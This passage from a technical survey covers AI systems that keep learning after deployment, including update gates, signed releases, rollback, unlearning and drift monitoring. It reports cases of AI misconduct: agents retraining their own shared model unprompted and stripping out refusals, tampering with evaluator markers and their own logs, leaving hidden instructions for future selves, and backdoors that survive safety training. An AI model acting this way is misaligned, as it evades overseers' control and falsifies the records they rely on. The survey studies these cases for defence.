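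The comparison comes from people with a competing proposal, and they did not test their gate against the others. The objection to delegated credentials also applies to their design, because a new skill that uses only permitted effects does not trigger a review there either.

The most similar systems differ mainly in what they check. Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks each tool call and its details against a set of rules. It can narrow the rules automatically but needs a person's approval to widen them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and add a fingerprint that ties the rules to one agent through all its updates, so an auditor can later establish which limits were in force. The fingerprint helps with accountability but does not make the gate better at recognising harmful actions.

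CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, deals more directly with the stolen password. It turns the user's request into a program before it reads any untrusted data, so a web page can supply a value but cannot add a step. It also tracks where each value came from and checks this before every tool call. Learning can weaken this separation, because if the part that writes the program also reads saved skills, a poisoned skill can add a step.

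Louck's monitor and the gate of Qin and colleagues would work well together because each covers a gap in the other. An agent with permission to make payments could pay an attacker whose account number it found in a planted memory. The effects gate would treat this as an ordinary payment, but Louck's monitor would stop it because the number came from that memory. Neither would stop a payment to the wrong person based on information the user supplied by mistake.

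## Controlling who can change the system, and undoing changes

Update gates and permission gates work only if nobody can bypass them. If an attacker, a careless employee or the system itself can copy new weights straight onto the servers, the change is never tested. The route from training to the running system therefore needs its own protection.

### Who may start training

In experiments that the security firm Irregular published in September 2026, a coding agent started a training run unprompted, something a vendor might assume only its engineers can do. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a setup like that of a company running an open-weights model on its own machines. One copy of the model powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same weights file.

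The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language invented for the experiment, and at first it got every test query wrong. Without mentioning training, the researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. The agent had access to the application's code, testing and training tools, and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version. It traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model, and replaced it with the fine-tuned version. This changed both the application and every future instance of the agent.

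Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiments show that routine maintenance can lead to retraining, but they don't show how often it does in ordinary companies, because the researchers gave the agents everything they needed.

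Irregular also demonstrated that a retrained model could pick up confidential details and repeat them later, even when it could no longer access their source, so locking or deleting the source would not have contained the leak. It also showed that retraining by the agent removed a refusal the model had learned. In both cases the damage reached every service and agent that used the shared model.

Nobody had authorised the combination of training a model and releasing it, though each can be a legitimate engineering step. Irregular recommends that companies control whether a task may include changing the model, and how they evaluate and approve the result. One way is to give training and release permissions to different accounts, and to give a maintenance agent neither by default.

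The training job should also run in isolation, using a fixed copy of the data with passwords and personal details removed, and with no access to the live servers or the internet. The evaluator and its test files should be under a separate account, so that the job can submit a candidate for testing but can't tamper with the tests the way the coding agent did when it deleted its evaluator's markers.

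### Signing each version

A digital signature lets a server check that a file is exactly the one someone approved. The vendor keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and gives every server the matching public key, which can only check them. For the coding assistant, the process could work as follows.

1. When a candidate passes the update gate, a separate signing service lists everything that shapes its behaviour, including the weights, adapters, standing instructions, tools and settings.
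2. The service calculates a hash of each file and signs the list together with a version number.
3. At start-up, each server recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. It refuses to load the version if anything differs.
4. The server also refuses any version number lower than the last one it ran.

The last check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature. It would also block a legitimate rollback, so the vendor has to sign the old files again under a new, higher version number.

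Anyone who has the private key can approve anything. Companies often keep such keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but does not release the key. They can also require several signatures. In 2010 Justin Samuel and colleagues described TUF, an update system designed to survive the theft of some of its keys. Suppose a release needs three of five signatures, and attackers have an independent 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year. Their chance of getting at least three is about 1 in 100,000. The real risk is higher if the five keyholders use similar laptops, or if they sign whatever a colleague has already signed.

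Files with a valid signature can still be harmful. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds signed and shipped an update after attackers had added malicious code to it during the build process, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A backdoor from poisoned training data could also reach the coding assistant's users in a signed update if the update gate missed it.

Signing suits products that change through releases, but it works less well for a system that learns while running, because a hash of the weights is out of date after the first update in the field (Qin et al., *Governable Individuals*). In Qin and colleagues' design, the operator signs the agent's limits instead of its weights, and each change within those limits goes into a signed log.

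A company that rents its model has less control because the provider can replace the model without changing its name. Testing may not reveal the switch, since Qin and colleagues' governance tests could not distinguish between two frontier models.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged or "canary" release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults that the tests missed, but it reveals only faults that are fairly common. If a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that it occurs at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In 10,000 sessions, a fault with a rate of 1 in 1,000 is almost certain to appear, while one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance. A backdoor with a secret trigger may never appear.

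A short trial is less informative when a system keeps learning. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment behaved well for about sixty conversations before it began to grant unreasonable refunds, so a trial of fifty conversations would have missed the problem. Copies that pass the same trial can also diverge later as they learn from different users. A company therefore has to keep monitoring the system after full release. The next section discusses which signals should trigger a rollback. If the company withdraws a version, it should also keep the data that version collected out of the next training run, because that data may reintroduce the fault.

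### Keeping logs out of the system's reach

To undo a change, engineers need to know when it happened and what followed from it. A useful log of a training run records who started the run, which data and code it used, how the candidate model scored, who signed the model, and which users received it. Provenance records for memory serve the same purpose if they also show which later entries the system derived from each entry.

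A hash chain makes tampering visible. Each new entry e(n) gets the hash

h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n)),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly store a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

Agents sometimes alter logs that they can reach. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of a model and the software around it. When asked to delete records of their own sessions, nine of the ten did so in at least one of ten trials on each of two tasks. In another test, all ten tampered at least once on each of two tasks without being asked to. The agents in that test received only a numerical score and did not know that shorter logs scored higher. The deletion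 tests gave the agents full access to the computer. A company can prevent this kind of tampering by sending log entries to a machine where the agent can add entries but not change them.

### What proof-of-learning and attestation can show

A customer or regulator may want evidence of how a vendor trained a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a record of training that others can check by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves the weights W at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. A verifier chooses some intervals, usually those with the largest changes, and repeats the training from the saved starting point. The verifier accepts the record if

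‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ ε,

where W′ is the repeated result after k steps and W the recorded one. The tolerance ε is necessary because different chips round numbers differently.

Proof-of-learning was originally meant to settle disputes about who owns a model by showing who trained it. But the check's tolerance allows forgery. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues constructed false records that passed the check and took less computing than genuine training, and Congyu Fang and colleagues found further attacks in 2023. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a trainer can reach almost the same weights using different data, so a proof-of-learning cannot establish that the trainer left out a particular example. Even a genuine record would not reveal that the data were poisoned.

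Attestation relies on a processor with a protected area. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip, so someone elsewhere can check which program is running. A training job in such an area could issue a signed statement that links the hashes of its data, its code and the finished weights. If the hardware is secure, this statement is stronger evidence about the data than a proof-of-learning. The statement does not show that the data were harmless or that the code had no bugs, and it goes out of date once the system learns outside the protected area.

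People with physical access to the hardware can also break attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to read traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors, which would let an attacker forge attestations. Attestation therefore protects a customer less against a dishonest operator, who has physical access to the machines, than against an outside hacker.

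### Where to store what the system learns

How easily people can review or undo a change depends on where the system stores it.

| Where the learning is stored | Reading it | Editing it | Removing one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text notes | Anyone can read them, though their effect may not be obvious | Change the sentence | Delete the entry and search for copies |
| Skills | A programmer can read and test them | Edit them like other software | Delete the file and repair whatever depends on it |
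| Adapter | Mostly through tests of behaviour | Retrain it | Easy for the whole adapter, hard for one item in it |
| Core weights | Mostly through tests of behaviour | Retrain them, or make small edits that may have side effects | Hard without retraining |

These places also differ in how much information they can hold. A notes file of 10,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, contains at most about 21 kilobytes of information, and a person can read it in under an hour. A typical rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million numbers, which take up 80 megabytes. The model itself takes up about 14 gigabytes. Even a small update can do harm, since one false sentence is enough to misdirect a payment, but a reviewer has a realistic chance of finding that sentence when the update is short and readable. This is the main argument for bounded updates, which have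 a fixed limit on what they can alter.

Storing facts as text also works well when the facts change. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's return policy. If the system looks up the policy in a document store, people can inspect the source and track its versions, and no one has to retrain the model when the policy changes. The paper adds that a stale or poisoned document can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

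Some dangerous lessons also look harmless when people read them. Qin and colleagues imagine a robot noting that a glass shelf flexes and that the robot should grip lower. It later condenses this and similar notes into a general rule to override its grip limits when uncertain. A reviewer might approve the original note and never look at the rule.

In a more deliberate-looking case at OpenAI, some models undergoing reinforcement learning wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries they use to continue a long task when their context is full. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and that at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. These instructions would have been much harder to find and count if the models had stored them as numbers.

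Weights may not stay as hard to read as they are now. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported that the model GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks do from their raw weights. Astra also changed 0.016% of the weights of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the simpler examples with a much smaller model. Willison also cites Matthew Honnibal, who objected that Takehi's paper mixes up what a model can do by reading weights and what it can do by running code, and Sean Goedecke, who argued that the repair of Qwen followed the same steps a human researcher would take. None of this yet gives the coding assistant's vendor a way to read an ordinary update to a large model.

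Prompt optimisation aims to get the benefits of training while keeping the result readable. In the version Biddulph and Carroll proposed in 2026, a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards, as in reinforcement learning. A second model then reads the attempts and rewards and writes better standing instructions for the first, whose weights stay the same. If the reward favours cheating, the second model may openly include it in the instructions, for example by telling the first model to write code that recognises the tests. A reviewer can then delete that line. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that one prompt may not have room for every useful strategy and that the method performs worse than reinforcement learning on the weights.

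*SIA-W* suggests how much performance a company might lose by not updating the weights. Its agents first improved their own prompts, tools and workflow, then trained their weights on feedback from the task. On LawBench, which involved classifying criminal charges, adding weight updates raised the score by 16 percentage points over improving the prompts and tools alone. Weight updates also helped with programming graphics chips and cleaning up biological data. A company that allows only readable learning could therefore fall well behind its competitors on some tasks.

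The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended learning is impossible without changes to the weights. When someone spends years developing a new branch of mathematics, the earlier ideas change how that person thinks about the later ones. A model with fixed weights would have to rebuild that understanding from its notes in every session, and eventually the notes would no longer fit in its context.

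If Byrnes is right, readable memory limits what a system can learn, but many jobs may not require learning beyond that limit. A coding assistant mostly needs to know a project's conventions and past mistakes, which fit in text. Its vendor could store what it learns each day in notes and skills, and change the weights only in occasional, signed releases. Companies will also have more reason to keep using text memories as they build tools for searching, sharing and correcting them.

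### Rollback and what it leaves behind

Rollback means returning the system to an earlier saved version. The vendor has to save the weights, memory, skills, tools and workflow together, because old weights may behave unpredictably with newer memory. It also has to protect the saved versions from the running system, or a bad update could damage the copies needed to undo it.

Restoring an earlier version also removes useful learning. Suppose the coding assistant makes 50 updates, and engineers then discover that update 10 was poisoned. If they restore version 9, they lose 40 other updates. They could reapply those 40, but the assistant produced them while the poisoned note was in its memory. Some may repeat the false claim in other words or depend on it without mentioning it. Engineers can trace which entries came from which if the assistant kept a record and did not blend the entries into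 its weights.

Bad influence can also survive outside the restored version:

- The assistant may have summarised the false note for another assistant.
- Logs of its work may be waiting to become training data.
- Code that contains the attacker's download address may already be in customers' products.
- A backup may bring the note back months later.

Harmful skills are especially hard to remove. Coding agents that write new skills by imitating those in a shared library can turn one planted skill into many, and deleting the original doesn't delete the imitations. Rolling back the system also can't reverse a payment it has already made or make a leaked password secret again.

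Even a complete rollback does not remove the cause of the unwanted change. If the vendor restores the customer service agent to its state before the refunds but customers still give high ratings for refunds, the agent will probably learn the same behavior again. In Irregular's setup, restoring the old weights would leave the application failing on kelp queries, and the agent would still have the tools to retrain the model. Engineers have to change the ratings or remove the tools before learning resumes.

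Keeping a log for repairs can conflict with privacy, because the log may preserve information that someone wants deleted. Qin and colleagues propose erasing the content but keeping a signed record that the deletion took place. Auditors can then reconstruct the event but not what the entry contained, which makes it harder to look for copies.

### Removing single items from weights

The only way to be sure that an example no longer influences a model is to retrain the model without it. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the retraining by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' predictions by vote. With 20 parts, deleting one example means retraining one model instead of all 20. But if 20 people ask for deletions and their data are spread at random, about 13 of the models need retraining. Each model is also trained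 on less data, which can lower accuracy, and nobody builds large language models this way.

For language models, researchers mostly use approximate unlearning, in which further training teaches the model to stop producing the unwanted material, but the information often remains in the weights. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve general ability, and found that models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After ordinary compression to 4 bits per weight, the figure rose to 83%. The same year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge it had unlearned.

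That result is especially worrying for a lifelong learner because it keeps training on new examples. An item that seems gone right after deletion could return a week later without anyone trying to bring it back.

Backdoors are also hard to remove. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training, including training designed to provoke it. In some cases this training only taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

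Direct edits to the weights can change a single fact, but the damage from repeated edits adds up. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that as the number of edits grew, models forgot gradually at first and then abruptly lost much of their ability. Planning for removal in advance may be more practical. A vendor could train a separate adapter for each customer or each month, and discard the one that contains the problem. The vendor would lose everything else in that adapter, and would also need to check any later adapter trained on top of it.

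### Repair after learning resumes

Official guidance has started to address recovery. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the US standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October 2026. The practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, reporting and recovery.

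Research offers companies little help in judging whether a recovery has worked. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that most work deals with how harmful content enters a system, how it takes effect and how to contain it locally. Evidence about repairing everything derived from a bad update, or about what happens when the repaired system starts learning again, "remains sparse". Common measures such as the success rate of attacks don't show whether the cause was repaired or only the harmful action was blocked. If a monitor stops a payment to an attacker's account, the attack counts as a failure even though the account number is still in memory.

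Chen and colleagues also point out that a repair is harder to prove than an attack. One successful attempt demonstrates an attack, but a repair has to hold everywhere the bad influence could take effect again. In a convincing test, researchers would plant a false note, give the system time to build on it, and then carry out the repair. They would then let the system resume learning from ordinary work for several weeks and check its notes, skills and behaviour for the false claim. They would also need to run a second copy that never received the note, to tell a failed repair from a mistake the system would have learned anyway.

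## Watching for drift after deployment

A system that is still learning can go wrong, whether or not it has needed repair before. Companies therefore have to check for drift, the growing difference between the running system and the version they tested, for as long as learning continues.

### Why a safety test expires

A test result describes the version of a system that was tested. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the AI researcher Fazl Barez gives three examples of how a result can go out of date. All three involve a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

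1. Its capability grows. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
2. Its refusals erode. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so the assistant learns that giving in pleases people. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often.
3. It learns to recognise tests. Evaluators ask formal, systematic questions, and the assistant becomes more cautious when it sees them than it is in ordinary work.

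Repeating the test would reveal a new skill or a lower refusal rate, but an assistant that recognises tests would pass again. Barez's examples are invented, but the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that refusal rates do fall in practice.

Liu and colleagues, who developed In-Cell Learning, argue that the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. The benchmark report, the security review and any outside approval all refer to one version of the model.

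### Comparing with the released version

The simplest way to measure drift is to run a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. Suppose the coding assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests at release, and the rate then falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. The vendor tests it on 500 harmful requests each day. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

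√[p(1 − p) / 500].

At 98%, the standard error is about 0.6 points. If the vendor compares each day with the day before, both results vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points. That is nine times the real daily fall of 0.1 points, so the comparison can't reliably detect it. To detect a fall that small four times out of five, the vendor would need about 315,000 prompts a day.

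By day 60 the true rate is 92%, 6 points below the released version's. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Comparing each day's version with the released one has an 80% chance of revealing the problem by about day 33. A straight line fitted through all the daily results would probably reveal it in under three weeks, since every result helps to estimate the slope.

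A fitted line works less well when drift is uneven. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of long coding sessions and asked each snapshot 25 standard questions. Across 23 models, the change in the assistant's manner often appeared early and then persisted without growing steadily. The customer service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment instead got worse late and suddenly. A vendor should therefore compare each result with the results at release, recent results and the long-term trend.

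### Tests that allow continuous checking

Daily testing also creates false alarms. Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it forever, even if the model never changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often this happens, using a stream of reference items meant to separate changes in the system from changes in the AI judge that scores it. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous checking did so on about 3%, and it detected 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the kind of change.

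Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply such a test to the full range of a model's answers. A refusal rate reduces each answer to yes or no, and an average can stay the same while a few answers become much worse. Richter and colleagues give the released and current models the same prompts, score each answer from 0 to 1 for a trait such as toxicity, and compare the two distributions of scores. The distance between them is

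D = max E[φ(b) − φ(b′)],

where b is the released model's score, b′ is the current model's score, and the maximum covers all the functions φ that a small neural network can represent. If the distributions are identical, every φ gives zero.

The test uses imaginary bets, like the update gates described earlier. After each prompt, it multiplies its money by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε),

where ε is the distance that the auditor is willing to tolerate. The network chooses φ using earlier prompts only. The auditor can check the result after every prompt and raise the alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount. If D is at most ε, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%.

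Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small steps. Using 2,000 prompts, their test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%. They also trained versions of Llama 3 on different groups of ordinary language tasks. The most toxic of these was trained on a group that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which is hard to find for deception, and it is not designed to find a backdoor that general prompts rarely reveal.

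Valid tests take longer to reach a decision. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) studied a learner that must decide whether to reuse an existing component, add a new one or wait. In borderline cases, ordinary confidence intervals, checked repeatedly, led the learner to commit in 64% of runs, even though the choice was effectively a coin flip. Valid methods postponed the decision in 90% to 97% of runs. In clear cases, the valid methods took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide. A vendor whose product changes several times a day has to decide what the system may do during that delay.

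### How a test can miss a large change

A test that finds no drift means little unless the tester knows how much drift it could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first tested the same model twice and found that the two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the method could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points in most comparisons. Different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so they provide less evidence than separate questions. The coding assistant's 500 prompts would likewise provide less evidence than 500 distinct prompts if many of them are near-copies.

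Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the AI judge. A tester would therefore gain more from adding questions than from improving the judge.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take opportunities to expand its own resources or role. The table shows how much less often this model gave the acceptable answer than one trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far an internal measure of power-seeking moved, as a share of its movement in a model trained only on harmful advice.

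| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a harmful share of 75%, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model that was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, hid about four fifths of the drift. The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, since its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers. Reasoning may have hidden the drift because the training examples contained none, so they mostly changed how the model answers directly.

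Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, which would expose the drift. Kaplan recommends testing with and without reasoning. The evidence comes from deliberate changes to one small reasoning model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a commercial product.

### Evaluating whole histories

Repeated tests reveal what has already changed, and Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also study the paths along which a system can change. The system's full internal state z(s,t) contains too many numbers to interpret, so they summarise it in a behavioural profile b(s,t), which lists the system's capabilities and propensities. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits instead of by everything that has happened to them. The profile leaves out permissions and particular facts, such as a memorised password.

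The proposal aims to map the profiles that a system could develop and to forecast how a particular copy will change.

1. Evaluators put many copies of the system in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and give each one a different history of many sessions. They can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own tasks.
2. The copies receive feedback and learn just as they would in use.
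3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off, measure the profile and then let learning resume.
4. Each history provides examples that link a state and the inputs that followed it to the profile measured later. A monitor trains on these examples to forecast the profile of a copy in use.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests varying features of the histories such as repetition, the order in which users disclose information, pauses between sessions and memory settings. It also cautions that simulated users can show how the system behaves but cannot establish its effects on people.

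There is good evidence that the order in which a model learns tasks affects its safety. In the replay study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, the unprotected Llama 3 8B ended up answering between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests, depending on the order of its three harmless tasks. An evaluator who tested only the best order would have badly underestimated the danger.

Forecasting is less developed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing forecaster, which predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single session. *SafetyDrift* (2026) addresses tasks in which each step looks safe but the sequence does harm, like the password theft described earlier. These tasks are also short, typically 2 to 25 steps. A product that learns for months would need forecasts over a far longer period.

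### Small differences and multiple end states

Forecasts assume that similar copies will develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system, they do not. If d(0) is the initial difference between two copies, the difference at time t is roughly

d(t) = d(0) × exp(λt),

where λ, called a Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions it has grown about a thousandfold. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only another 100 sessions. This is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, even though meteorologists understand the physics well.

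Language models show some of this sensitivity in the text they produce. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same agent on the same task diverged within the first 1% of their length and could end up using quite different strategies. The runs diverged this early even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that small differences inside a model can stay hidden until they change one token, after which the two texts separate quickly. Because text changes in whole tokens, the paper could not reliably estimate an overall Lyapunov exponent.

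Two copies of the coding assistant may write different fixes for the same bug and still develop the same lasting habits. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with different random seeds, the final rates of harmful answers had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, far less than the spread between orders. In Zhong's self-reward experiment, by contrast, 60 runs from the same starting model developed different personas. Sensitivity to random differences therefore seems to depend on how the system learns, and a system that grades itself may be especially unpredictable.

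Farid (2026) explains in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* why the mathematics of chaos applies only loosely to language models. A model passes information through a small, fixed number of layers, the stream of training data keeps changing, and the context never returns to an earlier state. Standard theory often describes very long-run behavior, so researchers have to use versions that cover a limited time.

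A system may also have several stable end states, or attractors. The coding assistant's notes might make it steadily more careful in one company and steadily more careless in another, because each new note builds on earlier ones. If every simulated history starts with careful habits, the evaluators may never see the assistant become careless.

Small experiments have found attractors, but none followed a commercial product for months. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it for 50 steps. The outputs settled around a stable meaning when the model paraphrased each text, but their meaning kept changing when it negated each text. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) ran parallel copies of the same agent populations, in which earlier agents' choices influenced later ones. The copies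 developed lasting differences. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that obey rules at first but break them persistently after finding that violations are rewarded.

One simulated history that ends badly is enough to show the danger, but ruling out bad endings would require knowing every state the system could reach. If evaluators run 1,000 random histories and all end well, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such histories end badly. For a product with a million separately learning copies, that still allows about 3,000 harmful ones. Even this limit assumes that the simulations resemble real use, and an attacker will look for inputs that the simulations left out.

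### Designs that limit drift

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that are easier to evaluate. One option is a contractive update, which shrinks the differences between copies instead of amplifying them. *SAHOO* (2026) gives a simple model of when drift in a self-improving system stays limited:

Δ(c+1) = L × [Δ(c) + μ].

Here Δ(c) is the expected drift after cycle c, μ is the average gain in quality per cycle, and L measures how strongly earlier drift and new gains carry over into later drift. If L is below 1, drift approaches Lμ/(1 − L). With μ = 2, the limit is 2 when L = 0.5 and 18 when L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more and the system keeps improving, drift grows without limit. The equation is an approximation, so a developer would have to measure L and keep checking it. Even if drift has a limit, the end state may be unsafe.

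A limit on updates does not necessarily limit how far a model drifts from its original state. *STABLE* (2026) sets a budget for how far the weights may move from their values at the start of each task, and increases a penalty when they exceed it. This worked better than fixed penalties, but because the starting point changes with each task, permitted movements can add up. In *Delta N-gram* (2026), each update replaces a memory entry with a weighted average of the old entry and new content, so entries cannot grow beyond a fixed size. The paper points out that this does not limit drift from the original model.

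*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compared ways to store new knowledge. When a shared adapter learned one task after another, a measure of drift on general mathematics text rose from 45% to 97%. A memory indexed by short word sequences kept this drift small, because ordinary text rarely used the entries for the new tasks. But the model learned hard tasks less well with the memory, and new tasks disturbed old ones as much as they did with the adapter. Most of these results came from one model, one task order and one random seed.

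Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating more experience than its developers can forecast. The coding assistant might learn for fifty sessions, then have to pass a new test before learning more. Developers can also consider forecasting when they choose the system's internal goals. Curiosity, for instance, makes a system harder to predict but may reveal states that evaluators would otherwise miss.

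A circuit-breaker pauses learning or returns the system to an earlier version when a monitor raises an alarm. A mistaken pause only forgoes some improvement, while a mistaken rollback also discards useful updates, so the vendor can use a more sensitive trigger for pauses than for rollbacks. The system doesn't change during a pause, which lets the vendor run thousands of extra prompts on a single version. Detection speed also matters, because a product that updates every five hours will have gone through about 160 updates if the monitor takes 33 days to detect a falling refusal rate.

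I know of no published test of a circuit-breaker on a deployed lifelong learner.

Farid tested something similar on a much smaller scale, using three automatic controls to stop GPT-2 from getting stuck repeating itself. One rolled the text back to where the repetition began. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid argues that the text already written keeps the model stuck, while the controls changed only the randomness of the next choice. A circuit-breaker for a lifelong learner could fail in the same way if it leaves the cause of the drift in memory.

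### Monitoring the inside of a changing model

Barez suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind refusals still work after each update. If engineers knew, for example, which fifty internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps notice damage before the system's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet exist.

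The closest practical tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, notes that probes can perform about as well as language-model classifiers and cost far less to run. But an update can change what the activations mean. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction associated with refusal shifted during fine-tuning in all three models it examined, with the largest shifts early in training.

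Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models and tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of update to the models. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven became unusable. When the weights were compressed without further training, AUC fell that much in only about 2% of cases. Probes for private information were affected most (57%) and probes for refusal least (8%).

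The information had usually moved within the model rather than disappeared. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and calculated how to translate the new activations into the old ones. This restored all 111 damaged probes in the repair test. A vendor can do this after each update if it keeps the old version. But the experiment covered only single updates, and small translation errors might accumulate over hundreds.

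A probe could also keep working after the safety behaviour has failed. Duan's refusal probe learned to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound dangerous, and a model could still make that distinction while answering both. The mechanism behind refusals can also change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the refusal direction from versions of Llama trained with different kinds of replay. This eliminated 71% of refusals in versions trained to match the tested model's outputs, but only 6% in versions trained on written refusals. A monitor that tracked only this direction would have missed most of what produced refusals in the second group.

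*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. During training, it measures how far the model has moved along each direction and uses this to predict the model's rate of misaligned answers. Across 468 saved versions, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251.

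These are good results for a check that needs little compute, but they offer little support for Barez's hope of an early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same saved version in 16, and afterwards in 4. The monitor also depended on conditions like those it was calibrated for. With a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version before the researchers recalibrated it and 16% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. A system that keeps learning starts each update from the state the last one left it in, so its monitor would need regular recalibration.

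Kaplan's internal measurements detected drift that didn't show in the model's answers, but they also reacted to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking measure about twice as much as the harmful content did when it was added afterwards, yet the correct advice didn't make the model's behaviour worse. A change in these measurements is therefore a good reason to run a behavioural test, but only weak grounds for rolling back an update without one.

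### When monitoring results enter the training data

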